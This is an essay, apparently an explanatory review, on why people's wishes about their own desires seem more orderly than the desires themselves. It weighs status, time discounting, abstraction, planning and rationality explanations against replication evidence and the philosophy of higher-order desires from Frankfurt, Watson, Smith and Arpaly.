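Green is above blue in two of the three rankings. If all rankings were equally likely at the start, a monkey whose tastes never changed would choose green over blue two thirds of the time.

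Chen and Jane Risen extended this argument in 2010 to the rating procedure that Kitayama and colleagues had used. A woman might rate two records 6 out of 10, although she really likes one at 6.4 and the other at 5.6. She will probably choose the one she likes better. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be closer to 6.4 and 5.6, so the chosen record will seem to have risen and the rejected one to have fallen, even though choosing didn't change her taste. Chen and Risen found this apparent change even among people who gave both sets of ratings before they chose.

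This objection affects Kitayama's two groups differently. The same bias should arise whether or not people have just seen a face, so it can't easily explain why faces and questionnaires mattered to the Japanese participants. But it might explain some of the effect among European Americans, and that was the part that seemed to need no audience. (It should also have produced a small effect among the Japanese participants who saw no social cues. They showed none, which suggests that the bias was small in these experiments or that chance hid it.)

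Egan, Bloom and Santos replied to Chen with a new experiment, also published in 2010, in which children and monkeys chose without seeing the options. A blind choice can't reveal a preference, yet both children and monkeys later tended to avoid the option they had passed over. So choosing may sometimes change what an animal likes, without any concern for approval. But a monkey whose preferences change this way presumably has no wish to be more consistent. At most, these results show that some ways of reducing inconsistency don't come from a desire for approval. They don't show where people's meta-desires come from.

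### The large replication

In the best-known type of dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter tells some of them that they are free to refuse and simply instructs the others to write. In many earlier studies, the opinions of those who were told they could refuse moved further towards what they had written. The usual explanation was that someone who feels forced to write can blame the experimenter, while someone who agreed freely has to face the inconsistency.

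Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 students. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. A third group suggested other policies for the university to consider. The table gives the average results after exclusions.

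| | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, instructed to | Wrote on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Increase in support since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

Writing against their own opinion made students slightly more favourable to the policy, but whether they were free to refuse made no difference. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect of the writing tends to support the core of dissonance theory, while Vaidis said that the results cast doubt on this method as evidence for dissonance.

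The results are also hard to explain by impression management. Arguments that a student freely agreed to write should reflect on him more than arguments he had to write, so he should have more reason to match his stated opinion to them. Students who were free to refuse also signed a form acknowledging that their arguments were for a university committee, but their opinions still didn't move further than the other students' did. The test wasn't perfect, because neither group felt completely forced or completely free. Students who were instructed to write rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for those who were told they could refuse.

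The discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change either. Among students who argued for the policy and were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted ended up *less* favourable to it. The students may instead have spent five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees and found a few of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, though they note that it doesn't explain the discomfort. If this is right, the change of opinion doesn't show a wish for consistency, private or public.

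The replication didn't vary whether anyone was watching, so it can't show how much an audience matters. It may tell us more about culture. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, the plan for a follow-up study, notes that earlier comparisons between cultures relied mainly on the choice procedure that Chen and Risen criticised. It proposes looking for cultural differences in the new data instead.

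### Doing what others expect

People often feel they ought to do what others expect even when they aren't hoping to impress anyone. Someone who needs the toilet during a lecture stays in her seat, and someone walking down a quiet hallway holds back a cough. *The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021) distinguishes this feeling from the pursuit of reputation. It quotes Adam Smith, who thought nature gave people both a desire for approval and a desire to be what *ought* to be approved of. Someone with only the first desire would be content to look as if she followed the rules. The paper adds that people who break the rules are often popular, so reputation can't be the only reason for following them.

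Their explanation starts with the brain, which uses about a fifth of the energy a person consumes and saves some of it by predicting what will happen. When a prediction is wrong, the brain has to use energy to process the surprise and learn from it. If a man does something his colleagues don't expect, they may react in ways he can't predict, and he will use energy dealing with their reactions. People therefore learn to feel anxious when they are about to violate an expectation, and this anxiety is the sense of should. In a popular essay, *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault-Brown argues that moral feelings make people predictable to themselves as well as to others.

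If this is right, a person has reason to be consistent even if nobody admires consistency, because it keeps the people around her predictable. This explanation would compete with the status account, but it is so far a theoretical model, and the claim that people conform to save energy is a hypothesis. *The epistemic value of conformity* (Tummolini and Pezzulo, 2021) describes the sense of "should" as fragile when its purpose is to reduce uncertainty. One possible weakness is that the motive would fade whenever conforming stopped making other people easier to predict.

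The sense of should also depends on other people, but on what they expect rather than whether they approve. The two often go together, as when friends expect a man to keep his promise and think well of him if he does. They conflict for someone with a reputation for being disorganised. His friends expect him to be late, but they would think better of him if he came on time. The sense of should, taken alone, would make him uneasy about changing, while a desire for approval would make him wish he were punctual. Most people say they want to be more conscientious than they are, as a desire for approval would predict. The sense of should better explains why people keep to what others already expect of them than why they want to be different.

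### What would count against the status account?

A good test would separate approval from the other things an audience brings, such as money or pressure. Researchers could repeat the letter-counting experiment without the €10 prize and tell the estimators that their judges admire people who revise their numbers. If approval drives consistency, these estimators' two numbers should be at least as far apart as those of people with no judges. If they kept their numbers close together anyway, that would count against the status account.

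That experiment would still measure behaviour. To measure the wish itself, researchers could offer people something that would make them more consistent, such as an app that holds them to the plan they made the night before, and let them accept or decline in private. They would also ask what each person's friends think of people who plan. If people whose friends laugh at planners wanted the app just as much as people whose friends admire planners, that would be strong evidence against the status account.

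A defender of the account can't appeal to an imagined audience here, because a person who pictured these friends would picture them laughing. The defender might say that she is picturing her mother instead. That may be right, but he would have to say so before seeing the results and predict that people with easygoing mothers don't want the app.

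## What else could make meta-desires look simpler?

Someone might want an app that holds her to last night's plan because she knows from experience that at six in the morning she will want something else. Her wish to be consistent would then come from how she values things at different times. Other explanations start from how people think about distant things, or from what plans are useful for. Each of these could make people's meta-desires simpler than their other desires even if they didn't care about approval.

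### Rewards that grow as they get closer

The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of willpower on the way people and animals value delayed rewards. They value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, but the value doesn't fall at a constant rate. The first day of waiting takes away far more than the hundredth. The usual formula is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is what the reward is worth now, A is what it will be worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Researchers call this hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve.

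Suppose k is 1 per day. A writer can spend the evening of day 10 drinking, which is worth 40 to him at the time, or stay sober and finish a story on day 13, which is worth 100.

| Day on which he considers it | Drinking on day 10 | Finished story on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 |

He prefers the story until day 9, when he values the two equally, and after that he prefers the drink. A researcher who questioned him on a random day before he drank would almost always find him patient. Monterosso and Ainslie, in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*, point out that researchers have often used such temporary preferences to explain addiction but have paid much less attention to the attempts at self-control that the same curves predict.

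The reversal depends on the shape of the curve. If each day of waiting reduced a reward's value to him by 20%, the story would be worth 1.28 times as much as the drink on every day up to day 10, and he would never change his mind.

A reviewer of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* gives the example of the writer John Cheever. A man like him often makes plans in the morning that he will frustrate in the afternoon, and over time he comes to see his behaviour as self-defeating. A meta-desire can arise this way without an audience. On day 0 the writer foresees that he will want to drink on day 10, and that because of this desire he will lose something he now values at 7.1 and gain something he now values at 3.6. So he has a reason to wish that he won't have the desire. He has this reason even if the approval term in the formula for the value of wanting something is zero, because the difference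 between drinking and not drinking is already −3.5.

Hyperbolic discounting also explains why preferences about distant rewards are orderly. When every delay is long, the differences between delays barely matter, and rewards rank by size alone. On day 0 the story is worth 1.96 times as much as the drink. Ninety days earlier it was worth 2.43 times as much, close to 2.5, the ratio of their full sizes. When rewards are near, their ranking depends on which comes next. A person's preferences about distant rewards therefore stay steady while her preferences about near ones change from hour to hour. The status account attributes the same kind of steadiness to approval. But distance doesn't reduce the number of sources, since the same drives produce the writer's distant and near rankings.

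This explains a wish for planning consistency much better than a wish for coherence, because the writer's ranking is already coherent on any given day.

The formula also has a problem with timing. On day 10 the difference between drinking and not drinking has become +15, so by the same formula he should now be glad that he wants the drink. Some people do feel that way for an evening, but many smokers still wish they didn't want a cigarette while they are lighting it. The curves give a person one preference at each moment, so by themselves they can't explain wanting a cigarette and wishing not to want it at the same time. Approval explains this more easily, because what the smoker believes her friends think needn't change when the cigarette is near.

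### Treating one choice as many

Ainslie has an answer, which is that a person can stop treating tonight as a single choice. Suppose the writer will face the same decision six more times, once every five days, and believes that whatever he does tonight he will do every time. On day 10 he is then choosing between two series. Seven evenings of drinking are worth

40 × (1 + 1/6 + 1/11 + 1/16 + 1/21 + 1/26 + 1/31) ≈ 57.5,

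and seven finished stories are worth

100 × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/14 + 1/19 + 1/24 + 1/29 + 1/34) ≈ 59.1.

He now prefers to stay sober, although the drink is in front of him. Tonight, drinking is worth 15 more than the story, but the six later choices are still far enough away that the story is worth more in each, by about 16.5 in total. With only five later choices, drinking would still win narrowly (56.2 to 56.1). Monterosso and Ainslie call evaluating a series of choices together "choice bundling".

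Bundling works only if he believes that tonight's choice affects the later ones. In this example, staying sober tonight would have to raise his chance of staying sober on each later occasion by about 91 percentage points. If there were twenty later choices instead of six, about 52 points would be enough. So a man with a long future and a firm belief that one drink leads to another has a strong reason to keep to his rule, while a man who thinks each night stands alone has none. (Self-signalling relies on a similar link between present and future acts, through what a person remembers about himself.)

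Here the writer can want to drink and wish he didn't, because he prefers drinking when he considers the single choice and abstaining when he considers the series. He also has a reason to value consistency itself, since a lapse would make him lose confidence in the whole series. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie moves closer to formal coherence by arguing that an intention can prevail for long only if it is stable. Stability, he argues, requires commensurability (being able to compare everything on one scale), transitivity, and making the same choice whatever the context. If the writer can decide that tonight doesn't count because an old friend is in town, for example, he can find a similar reason five days later, and the choices are no longer bundled.

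"Requires" is probably too strong, though, since even someone with circular preferences can keep to a plan by refusing to reconsider it. Bundling gives people a reason to want consistency within a series of similar choices, which is much less than wanting one utility function for everything they care about.

The evidence for hyperbolic discounting is better than the evidence for bundling as the basis of the will. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie (2012) calls hyperbolic discount curves well-established facts but admits that the bundling theory goes beyond the documented facts and common sense. He writes that if bundling is central to how people form intentions, it has received "amazingly little recognition", and that people experience themselves as basically unitary. Someone who keeps a promise to herself rarely notices that she is adding up a series of future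 rewards.

A pigeon experiment that Ainslie published in 1974 is some of the best evidence that an animal can act against its own future preference without caring about its reputation. The pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or wait for more, and most of them pecked. When Ainslie added an earlier key that they could peck to prevent the temptation from appearing, three of the ten birds pecked it consistently. They stopped when it no longer had that effect. These birds acted as a person with opinions about their own desires might, though pigeons presumably have no such opinions.

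The time account can explain only some of people's meta-desires. It fits a student who wants to stop procrastinating. It explains little about the larger group of students who wanted more emotional stability, because someone who wants to worry less isn't trading a small reward today for a larger one next week. It fits the students who were tired of constant planning even less well.

### Leaving out the details

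People may also describe their meta-desires in simple terms because they think about them from a distance. This explanation applies construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to *Temporal Construal*, people picture distant future events through a few abstract features that seem to capture their essence, and near future events through concrete and incidental details. *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) extended this to things that are far away in space, concern other people, or are unlikely to happen.

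They explain why abstraction makes thoughts tidier. To think of playing ball as "having fun", a person has to leave out the ball. She also has to choose one of several possible meanings, since she could have thought of it as "exercising" instead. She then drops any details that don't fit, or changes them to fit. If she thinks of a slow game as exercise, for instance, she loses the detail that it was slow. The resulting thought is simpler and more coherent than the original. It also contains something new, because "having fun" implies that the game was good and connects it with parties and holidays.

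Trope and Liberman also explain why people would think about distant events in general terms. A woman who plans to contact a friend next month will probably still want to contact him then, but she may have no internet connection to send the email she has in mind. The general goal is more likely than the detail to still apply, so it is more useful to plan with. They think people extend this habit to cases where it isn't needed. For example, they predict that students will ignore the quality of a lecture room when the lecture is far off, even if the students already know which room it will be.

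Many meta-desires are distant in more than one of these ways. A man who wishes he enjoyed exercise is thinking about the coming years and about someone he may never become. If he thinks about that person in general terms, he will picture someone fit and cheerful, and overlook the day when that person has to choose between a run and his daughter's school play.

On this view, distance makes desires look tidy, whether or not they are about other desires. This leads to a prediction that doesn't follow from the status account. A distant object-level desire, such as "I'd like to live by the sea one day", should look as tidy as a distant meta-desire. Someone's meta-desires about the next ten minutes should look as untidy as her appetites. For example, she might wish she didn't want a second biscuit, felt like going to the party, and minded less about the washing-up. Researchers could test this by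 asking people for object-level desires and meta-desires about both this afternoon and ten years from now. If the two kinds looked equally tidy at the same distance, approval wouldn't be needed to explain why meta-desires look simpler.

Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, in *When values matter* (2009), come closest to testing the theory on ideals. According to *Manipulating the odds*, they measured people's values and had them read eleven descriptions of hypothetical situations, each with a behaviour that matched one of the values. People's values correlated more strongly with their intentions for the distant future than with those for the near future. In another of the experiments, practical considerations predicted the nearer intentions. So a woman who values helping others might promise to volunteer for several hours next year but hesitate to commit to next week.

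But ideals can conflict too. *Manipulating the odds* also cites work by Rixom and Mishra, in which people who were thinking abstractly tended to be more honest, but less honest when dishonesty would bring money to a charity. Abstract thinking seems to have brought out whichever value the situation favoured.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the central claim in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a more abstract and a more concrete description of everyday actions. Making a list, for example, could be "getting organized" or "writing things down". In one group, members imagined doing 19 such things either tomorrow or next year.

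People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that distance made people's answers more abstract, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | none suitable | 0.03 |
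| Social (a dissimilar person) | none suitable | −0.27 |

Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that chance would not easily explain, and the effect was so small that a new experiment would need almost 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The median earlier experiment had 70. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of earlier studies by Maier and colleagues, which corrected for publication bias and estimated an effect near zero.

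Other researchers randomly selected published studies on the theory and repeated 20 of them with samples two and a half times as large. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of the 20 failed to replicate.

In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory object that the replication's samples included many inattentive people and some non-native speakers, that some translations changed the meaning, and that some instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They reanalysed some of the data and ran a new study, and found an effect of distance in time in both. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because Calderon and colleagues got the same estimate for time, 0.08, after removing everyone who failed a question about the instructions. The dispute remains unresolved, and time is the kind of distance that matters most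 for wishes about one's future self.

The odd result for social distance bears on the status account. A separate group rated the abstract descriptions as clearly more positive than the concrete ones. For example, "getting organized" sounds better than "writing things down". When participants imagined someone similar to themselves, they picked the abstract description more often, especially where it was the more flattering one. The effect of social distance disappeared after Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the descriptions were. People had apparently chosen flattering descriptions for someone like themselves, and on this measure, that looks the same as abstract thinking. People could also choose flattering descriptions when they say who they wish they were.

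Calderon and colleagues didn't test the finding that values predict distant intentions better than near ones, so it may hold up. If it does, it may need a different explanation, since distance seems to change abstraction very little. One possible explanation is that people's diaries are full for next week but empty for next year, so they can promise time next year without giving up anything specific.

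### Distant thoughts for show

Hanson built on construal-level theory and proposed that distant thinking has a social purpose. In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, he argues that a social mind must balance making good decisions against looking good to others, and thinking in detail against thinking in outline, which takes less effort. Detail is worth the effort for things that are near and likely, where a bad decision would do the most harm. A bad decision about distant or hypothetical matters does little harm, but other people still judge what a person says about them. Hanson concludes that a mind could do well by using outlines to make a good impression and details to decide what to do.

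One of his examples is that people say they want to lose weight but don't exercise more or eat less. The wish comes from far thinking, while decisions about what to have for lunch come from near thinking. He adds in *Beware Far Values* that far thinking uses fewer, more uniform categories and gives basic values too much weight compared with practical constraints.

This combines the abstraction and status accounts: approval determines what a meta-desire is about, and distance makes it short and general. It might also fix a weakness in Byrnes's proposal by explaining why the wish to be admired sounds brief even when what one's friends admire is complicated.

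Hanson also discusses an experiment in which people thinking abstractly were more likely to answer in line with their values, for instance about going out of their way to recycle a phone battery. People given no prompt answered like those prompted to think concretely. Hanson infers in *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals* that concrete thinking is the usual mode. If he is right, a questionnaire about the kind of person they would like to be puts people in a frame of mind they are rarely in.

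A reader of Hanson's objected that dieters are usually well aware of the conflict between what they want now and what they want in the long run, and often talk about it. Hanson's explanation requires people to be largely unaware of such inconsistencies, because noticing them would spoil the good impression. This is a serious problem for applying his idea to meta-desires. The smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke knows that she does want to, and may readily admit it. Hanson could reply that admitting a fault and regretting it also makes a good impression. That may be true, but then people aren't making a good impression by using the near-far divide to hide the conflict from themselves.

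Unlike plain construal-level theory, his version predicts that distant wishes should become more flattering as well as more general. If distance only removes detail, a man's private hope for a long retirement of television and beer should stay just as frank however far away it is, but if distant thinking serves the man's image, the hope should turn into something like "time to relax and read".

The failed replications weaken Hanson's idea too, but less than they weaken the original theory. People may describe themselves more flatteringly when a question is hypothetical just because their answer doesn't commit them to anything, whether or not they think about the question more abstractly.

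### What plans are for

Orderly desires are useful to a person who makes plans, whether or not anyone admires her for them. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people plan, rather than decide at each moment what would be best, because they have little time to think and many projects, which have to fit together and fit what other people are doing. A woman who decides in January to visit her brother in March can book leave, turn down another invitation and let him buy theatre tickets. She doesn't have to work out in February whether the visit is still the best use of that weekend.

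Considering every possible plan would be hopeless. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026) that someone who has K options at each of N steps faces K^N possible sequences. Five options at each of ten points in a day make 9,765,625 sequences. People cope by abandoning unpromising branches early, breaking a task into parts and not looking very far ahead. In one game, players traced a path through disks of different sizes as the disks scrolled down a touchscreen, and earned more for larger disks. To save effort, they looked fewer steps ahead or updated their plan less often, and were more reluctant to be careless about the steps they did consider.

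Bratman thought a person's plans could do their job only if they were consistent with each other and with her beliefs, if she filled in the means as she went along, and if she didn't reopen them without a good reason. Desires don't face the same demands. She can reasonably want to spend Saturday with her brother and also want to spend it at a conference in another city, but planning to do both would be a mistake.

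This could explain why meta-desires contain fewer conflicts. Once she has decided to run on Saturday mornings, she has a reason to wish to feel like running then rather than sleeping. Her plans already have to fit together, so the wishes that support them will mostly fit together too. Those wishes could be consistent even if they came from many different drives, since she might run for her health, save for her children and study out of curiosity.

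The planning account applies only to wishes that belong to a plan. Scott Alexander could enjoy the thought of speaking Swahili without ever scheduling lessons, so his daydream never competed with anything else for his time. The account therefore predicts that people who are trying to change will have fewer conflicting wishes than people who only say they would like to. The status account gives no reason to expect this, since an idle wish can bring as much imagined approval as a serious one. Baranski and colleagues asked people whether they were trying to change, and could have tested the prediction if they had kept every wish that each student wrote down.

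Planning also takes effort, so a person who wanted only its benefits wouldn't want to plan everything. In Kuperwajs and colleagues' plan-until-habit model, a person thinks ahead to a certain depth and relies on habit beyond it. Such a person might already plan about as much as is useful to her, and would then have no reason to wish to plan more. If people wished to plan more because planning is useful, we should find that wish mainly in people whose plans keep failing, and the opposite wish in people who over-plan. Uziel and colleagues' finding that people want self-control when they lack it and need it fits this well. On rating scales, though, nearly everyone wants more conscientiousness, which looks more like admiration for a trait than a judgement about how much of it is useful.

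### Wanting to have reasons

The psychologist Keith Stanovich proposed that some people have a separate motive for putting their desires in order. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), he distinguishes the ability to criticise one's desires from the motive to do so. Someone with the ability can think about a desire without acting on it at that moment. Frankfurt's wanton addict may be clever enough to do this but never bother. On Stanovich's view, he lacks the master rationality motive, a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Stanovich credits the philosopher David Velleman with identifying this motive in 1992.

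The criticism aims at what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration, meaning that a person's object-level preferences agree with her preferences about them. It differs from both coherence and planning consistency. The unhappy smoker lacks it even if each of her two rankings is coherent. A woman who asks whether she has a reason for each desire will endorse some and disown others, and what she endorses is likely to be tidier than what she feels. She may also find that many of the desires she keeps rest on the same few reasons, such as her health or her family.

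If Stanovich is right, two people who are equally intelligent and care equally about approval could still differ in how orderly their meta-desires are, because one of them cares more about having reasons. The status account would have to explain that difference by the people around them. The two accounts also make different predictions about unpopular conclusions. Someone with the master rationality motive might reason his way to giving away half his salary, wish he were less attached to money, and keep that wish even after his friends come to disapprove of it.

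Stanovich's case for the motive is largely philosophical. He also offered a scale for measuring it, but people could score high because they want approval, since saying that you like to have reasons for what you do makes a good impression. Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiments may be better evidence. Their subjects often changed a choice to fit a rule they had accepted, though some may have been deferring to the experimenter.

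Stanovich also thinks the struggle for integration can make people's object-level preferences less stable, more sensitive to context and more likely to violate the axioms of utility theory. In this respect people can be less rational than bees. He cites Leonard Lee, On Amir and Dan Ariely, who found in 2009 that people who relied more on their emotions chose between products more consistently. Wanting more orderly choices can also make a smoker's choices less consistent. If she has no wish to quit, she will take a cigarette whenever she feels like one. If she is trying to quit, she may refuse one after seeing a health warning and accept one from a friend an hour later.

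If so, the contrast between tidy meta-desires and untidy object-level desires is partly due to whatever makes the object-level desires untidy. This would also fit Uziel and Baumeister's finding that people who wanted more self-control exerted less of it under demanding conditions. But it isn't evidence for Stanovich's motive over the desire for approval, because someone who tries to quit to please her husband will waver in the same way.

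### Predictions and evidence

These explanations can all be partly true, even of one wish. A man who wishes he saved more may discount the future steeply, picture his old age only in outline, need money for a plan to move abroad, and enjoy the thought of his friends' respect. To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers have to look at cases where some apply and others don't.

| Explanation | Why meta-desires look tidier | What it predicts | Evidence |
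|---|---|---|---|
| Status or approval | Other people's opinions are steadier than appetites | The wish for consistency follows what a person's friends admire | People act consistently when it pays; few tests of the wish itself |
| Time | From a distance, rewards rank by size | For a single choice, the wish fades as temptation comes near, even when nobody is watching | Good for temporary preferences, weaker for bundling; little to say about wishes for calm |
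| Abstraction | General descriptions leave out the details that clash | Distant object-level desires look as tidy as distant meta-desires | Very small or no effects of distance in Calderon and colleagues; defenders report an effect of time |
| Abstraction for show | Distant thoughts serve a person's image | Distant wishes become more flattering as well as more general | Abstract descriptions do sound better, but dieters and smokers know about the conflict |
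| Planning | Plans have to fit together | People who are trying to change have fewer conflicting wishes than people who only wish to | Good for the limits on planning; the link to meta-desires is an inference |
| Master rationality motive | People disown desires for which they see no reason | Tidiness differs between people who care equally about approval | Mostly a philosophical argument; some support from revised choices |

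## Should meta-desires overrule the desires they are about?

A smoker may wish she didn't crave cigarettes because her friends look down on smoking, because she values her health more when no cigarette is near, or because she plans to run a marathon. Any of these could explain her wish, but none establishes that she should follow it instead of her craving.

Philosophers have asked whether a desire or the meta-desire about it is really a person's own, and which of the two she has better reason to follow. These questions can have different answers. A man might identify completely with his wish to be thin and starve himself because of it, so the desire he regards as most his own harms him.

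### The case for authority

Frankfurt was mainly concerned with which desires are a person's own. The unwilling addict in his example can disown the craving because he has sided against it, which Frankfurt called identifying with one desire rather than another. This explains how someone, such as an addict who gives in, can do what he most strongly wants and still feel defeated, which the strength of his desires alone would not explain.

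David Lewis went further and used meta-desires to define value, in his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing to be desiring to desire, so an addict may want his high without valuing it, because he doesn't want to want it. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible. On this view, a man who wants to find out whether solitude is a value should picture the quiet mornings and empty Sundays in detail and ask himself whether he wants to want them.

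Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). What a person can correctly call good depends on attitudes, though these may be better informed than her current ones. The definition leaves open who "we" are. If two people imagined the same solitary life equally well but only one wanted to want it, it might be a value only for that person.

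Michael Smith started from a puzzle about moral judgement. When a woman judges that she ought to visit her father, she seems to be expressing a belief. Her judgement also seems to bring some motivation, which requires a desire. But beliefs and desires are separate states, so it is hard to see how having one could guarantee having the other. Smith favoured the solution that her belief is about what people would desire under suitable conditions. Tiredness or despair can still leave her unmoved by what she judges best, which Smith counted as a failure of rationality.

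In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he described the conditions more fully. A person has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if her desires were maximally informed, coherent and unified. To reach that state she would correct her false beliefs, add the relevant true ones, and look for general desires that make sense of her specific ones.

The ideal version of a person advises her but doesn't set an example for her to copy. Smith illustrated this with a squash player who has just lost humiliatingly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. A fully rational version of the player would feel no such urge and could walk over to shake hands, but he would tell the actual player to stay away from his opponent.

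Lewis gives authority only to the meta-desires that people would have after imagining things vividly. Smith gives it to a whole improved set of desires, and improving the set can mean changing either a meta-desire or the desires it is about. For example, a student who loves novels, plays and poems and wishes she loved accounting might become more coherent by losing the wish. So under either theory, the smoker doesn't have to obey the wish she happens to have at dinner.

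### One more desire in the contest

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked why a person should care about her higher-order desires. They are desires too, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. She might have two opposed second-order desires and not care which of them wins, which would make her a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could pick a winner, but then the same question arises about that desire.

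Frankfurt foresaw this regress and wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question remains. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go up another level. And if the commitment is what matters, the person could commit directly to a course of action, without any desire about his desires. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of his higher-order attitudes. Scanlon noticed this shift when he reread Frankfurt's articles. Being wholehearted would end the conflict, but the person could still be mistaken.

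Watson thought the important distinction was between wanting something and valuing it. The squash player comes from his paper, as an example of someone who wants to do something he doesn't value at all. The player wants to hurt his opponent but sees no merit in it, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends he would give, when calm and honest with himself, as his account of a good and defensible life.

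On this view, people usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires should prevail. If a smoker decides that quitting is worth the trouble, her reasons for quitting are also reasons to want her desire to abstain to prevail. Her meta-desire has only as much authority as those reasons give it.

A puzzle about addiction supports Watson here. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) considers the suggestion that an addict wants to lose his desire for heroin merely as a means to being healthy. But he wants heroin more than he wants health. If his meta-desires simply served his object-level desires, he should wish even more strongly to lose his desire for health, because it gets in the way of the heroin. Few addicts seem to wish for that. The strengths of his object-level desires therefore can't explain his wish, while a judgement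 that health is worth more than heroin could. (A preference he formed when no heroin was near might explain it too.)

*It's Easy Being Free* points out that a person whose second-order volition conflicts with her first-order one can also resolve the conflict by revising the second-order volition. This may even be the more rational course, since second-order volitions are arguably more responsive to reasons. For example, a man who has wished for years that he enjoyed parties might do better to stop wishing it.

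Watson's own account needs a reason for trusting calm moments so much. He argued that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, and that if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. This shows that she needs some values, but not that her current ones are right. He also conceded that crediting most people with coherent life plans is something of a fiction.

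He also did not see the appetites as opposed to value. Some activities are worth doing only because people have an appetite for them. If someone abolished hunger and fed everyone tasteless capsules, people would be just as well nourished but would still have lost something. Anyone who wishes she had fewer or weaker appetites should consider that kind of loss.

### When the unendorsed desire is better

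In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways question him, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise for what he does. During their time together he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in, although he couldn't state it as a reason. Huck believes he ought to want to turn Jim in, but his desire not to is the better one, even though he would disown it.

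Frankfurt could accept all of this, because he asked which desires are a person's own, and perhaps Huck is estranged from his best impulse. But the case shows that endorsing a desire doesn't imply having more reason to follow it. Smith and Lewis have an easier reply, because a better-informed Huck, or one who had vividly imagined being a slave, would presumably not want to want to return Jim. But this reply is little help to Huck on the raft, because he has to decide with the views he has.

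Arpaly also describes a chemistry student, Emily, who believes she should finish her doctorate but feels restless and unhappy, and eventually leaves. Her restlessness is a response to many signs that the work doesn't suit her, though she dismisses it as laziness or nerves. If that is right, Emily would have been wrong to let her considered wish to be a keen chemist overrule her restlessness.

A smoker's craving for nicotine continues whatever she learns about her lungs, whereas Emily's restlessness would probably lift if the programme changed to suit her. One way to decide how much to trust a desire, then, is to ask whether it would change if the reasons for it did. Both object-level desires and meta-desires can pass or fail this test. The man who wishes he enjoyed parties, and would go on wishing it however many miserable parties he attended, has a meta-desire that fails.

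### Repairs at sea

Stanovich thinks philosophers have been too ready to treat a person's highest-order desire as her true self. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, a person can examine any of her desires, whatever its order, but only by relying on others for the moment.

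His example is John, who smokes and would prefer not to want to. John can also compare that second-order preference with his preference for smoking. If he cares more about the second-order preference, this third-order judgement ratifies his wish and adds to the pressure on him to see a doctor, join a programme or stay out of smoky bars. If he cares more about smoking, he still wishes he didn't want to smoke, but his judgement doesn't ratify that wish. He will probably do little about it, and in time the wish may weaken.

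Stanovich thinks most people can manage at most about three levels outside social matters. Even the third level doesn't settle the matter, because John could question that judgement too, by asking whether he reached it an hour after a cigarette or an hour before one.

The method can fail because the judgement a person relies on to assess their other desires may itself be faulty. Stanovich warns that people's higher-order judgements may come from ideas that spread well but harm the people who hold them. A girl who has absorbed the idea that good women don't get angry may judge all her anger by it, including anger that would have helped her notice someone was mistreating her. But to notice that the idea is the problem, she also has to rely on something else, perhaps her experience of getting angry with a friend without anything terrible happening.

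### Where people find the true self

Readers tend to side with Huck's impulse in Twain and with the addict's wish against his craving in Frankfurt. In both cases, they could be siding with the desire they approve of, whatever its level.

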